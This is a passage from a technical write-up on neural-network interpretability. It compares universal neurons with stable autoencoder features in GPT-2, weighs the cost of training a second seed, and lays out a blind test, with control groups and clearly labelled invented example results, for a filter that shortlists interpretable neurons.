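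The kinds of units that recur also differ. The most common explanations for unstable features in GPT-2 involved spelling, such as words that start with "Whit" or "Wal". The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 percent of explanations for unstable features and 11.3 percent of those for stable features, which more often described phrases. The most common type of universal neuron, however, responds to a single word or piece of a word. This may be partly because these neurons are mostly in the first two layers, while the autoencoders were trained on layer 7. Stable features were also active more often than unstable ones (0.44 percent of tokens compared with 0.18 percent), whereas universal neurons are active less often than other neurons.

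Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many of the features that recur across transcoders trained from different seeds are copies of single neurons. These features are active only about a third as often as the neurons they copy, so they seem to capture the neurons' strongest activations. The neurons' broader activations fall into several coherent groups, as expected of polysemantic neurons. But these neurons aren't necessarily universal, because the transcoders were all trained on the same language model.

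### When a second seed is worth its cost

Where several seeds already exist, as with Stanford's GPT-2 models and PolyPythias, the filter costs only the correlations and is worth trying. Training a new model just to use it is harder to justify. If a share $b$ of all neurons is interpretable and the filter has precision $\pi$, the number of neurons a researcher avoids scoring while finding $K$ interpretable ones is

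$$K\left(\frac{1}{b} - \frac{1}{\pi}\right)$$

With $b$ at 10 percent, $\pi$ at 80 percent and $K$ at 1,000, this is 8,750 neurons. If scoring a neuron cost 10 cents, the second model would save money only if it cost less than $875. Cheaper scoring lowers that limit. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, EleutherAI's scoring system reduced the cost of scoring about 150-fold.

There are two other reasons to train a model from a second seed. First, someone who wants explanations that transfer between models needs to know which neurons recur, however much compute that takes. Second, recurrence provides evidence beyond interpretability scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the features could still get high interpretability scores, but few were stable.

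If a second model is worth training, so is a third, because it removes most chance matches between polysemantic neurons. For a model with no second seed, shortlisting neurons that have the traits of universal neurons takes less compute than training another model.

### A blind test of the filter

Before relying on the filter, a researcher should test it on a sample. For GPT-2 medium, four groups of 300 neurons would be enough to detect a useful difference:

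| Group | How to choose it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Excess correlation above 0.5, with one neuron from each set of near duplicates | Estimates precision |
| Random | Any neurons below the threshold | Estimates the base rate and recall |
| Matched on frequency | Neurons below 0.3, from the same layers and with similar activation frequency | Tests whether rare activation explains the advantage |
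| Matched on all traits | The same, with similar skew, kurtosis and weight norm too | Tests whether the second model adds anything to a single-model shortlist |

Matching on frequency matters because some scoring methods favour rarely active units. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) notes this bias in a method that uses short excerpts. Universal neurons are rarely active, so they could score higher without being easier to understand. If there are too few neurons for the last group, the researcher should report how many matches are missing instead of loosening the criteria until every neuron has a match.

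The test should use text that wasn't used to compute the correlations, with one set of documents for writing explanations and another for scoring them. For each neuron, a language model reads 20 passages, 10 with the neuron's strongest activations and 10 spread over the rest of its range, and writes a short explanation. The model shouldn't be told which group the neuron is from. The weaker activations matter because the neurons that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested did worse over their whole range.

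A second language model then gets the explanation and 100 new passages in random order, and predicts whether the neuron is active in each. Half of the passages should contain an activation of at least a tenth of the neuron's maximum, again spread over its range, because a cut-off of zero would include many noisy activations. The other half should contain no positive activation, and some of these passages should include the words on which the neuron is most often active elsewhere. Otherwise, an explanation that names a word would pass even if the neuron responds to that word only in a particular context. Because the halves are equal, a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5.

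To guard against misleading scores, the researcher can test each neuron against an explanation written for another neuron in its layer, which shows how high a vague description can score. The researcher can also catch polysemantic neurons like the one in *DUNE* by sorting the active passages into clusters by topic or wording and scoring the explanation on each cluster separately. A neuron might pass if its explanation scores at least 0.8 overall and at least 0.7 in every sizeable cluster. A person should also examine about 50 neurons from each group, without knowing which group each came from, to check the language models' work.

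Many neurons in the last layers are better described by the tokens they promote or suppress, so the explaining model should also be given these tokens for all four groups. A separate test should check whether the model's description of a neuron predicts other tokens that the neuron affects. Entropy neurons and neurons that switch off attention heads will probably still fail, and the researcher should list them separately as failures of the scoring method.

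The results might look like one of these invented cases, which give the share of neurons that pass:

| Case | Universal | Matched on frequency | Matched on all traits | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 25% | 30% | Keep the filter |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 75% | Use the traits and skip the second model |
| 3 | 40% | 35% | 38% | Drop the filter |

With 300 neurons per group, the 95 percent margin of error for a difference between two groups is about 6 to 8 percentage points. The 5-point gap in case 2 between the universal neurons and the neurons matched on all traits is therefore too small to justify a second model, and so are both gaps in case 3. Single-token neurons in layers 0 and 1 might pass so easily that they hide a failure in other layers, so the researcher should also report results by depth and drop the filter only in layers where it fails.

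The filter's recall depends on how many neurons in the random group pass. If 10 percent of them pass, plus or minus about 3.4 points, and 80 percent of universal neurons pass, the filter finds between 7 and 14 percent of the interpretable neurons. That is enough for collecting examples but too low for cataloguing the model's features.

The filter can also beat every control group and still not be worth using. If 60 percent of universal neurons and 40 percent of random ones passed, the filter would reduce the scoring needed per interpretable neuron by only a third, and it would miss about 98 percent of the interpretable neurons. A reasonable rule, set before the test, is to drop the filter and score neurons directly if universal neurons pass less than twice as often as random ones, or if their advantage over the frequency-matched group is within the margin of error.
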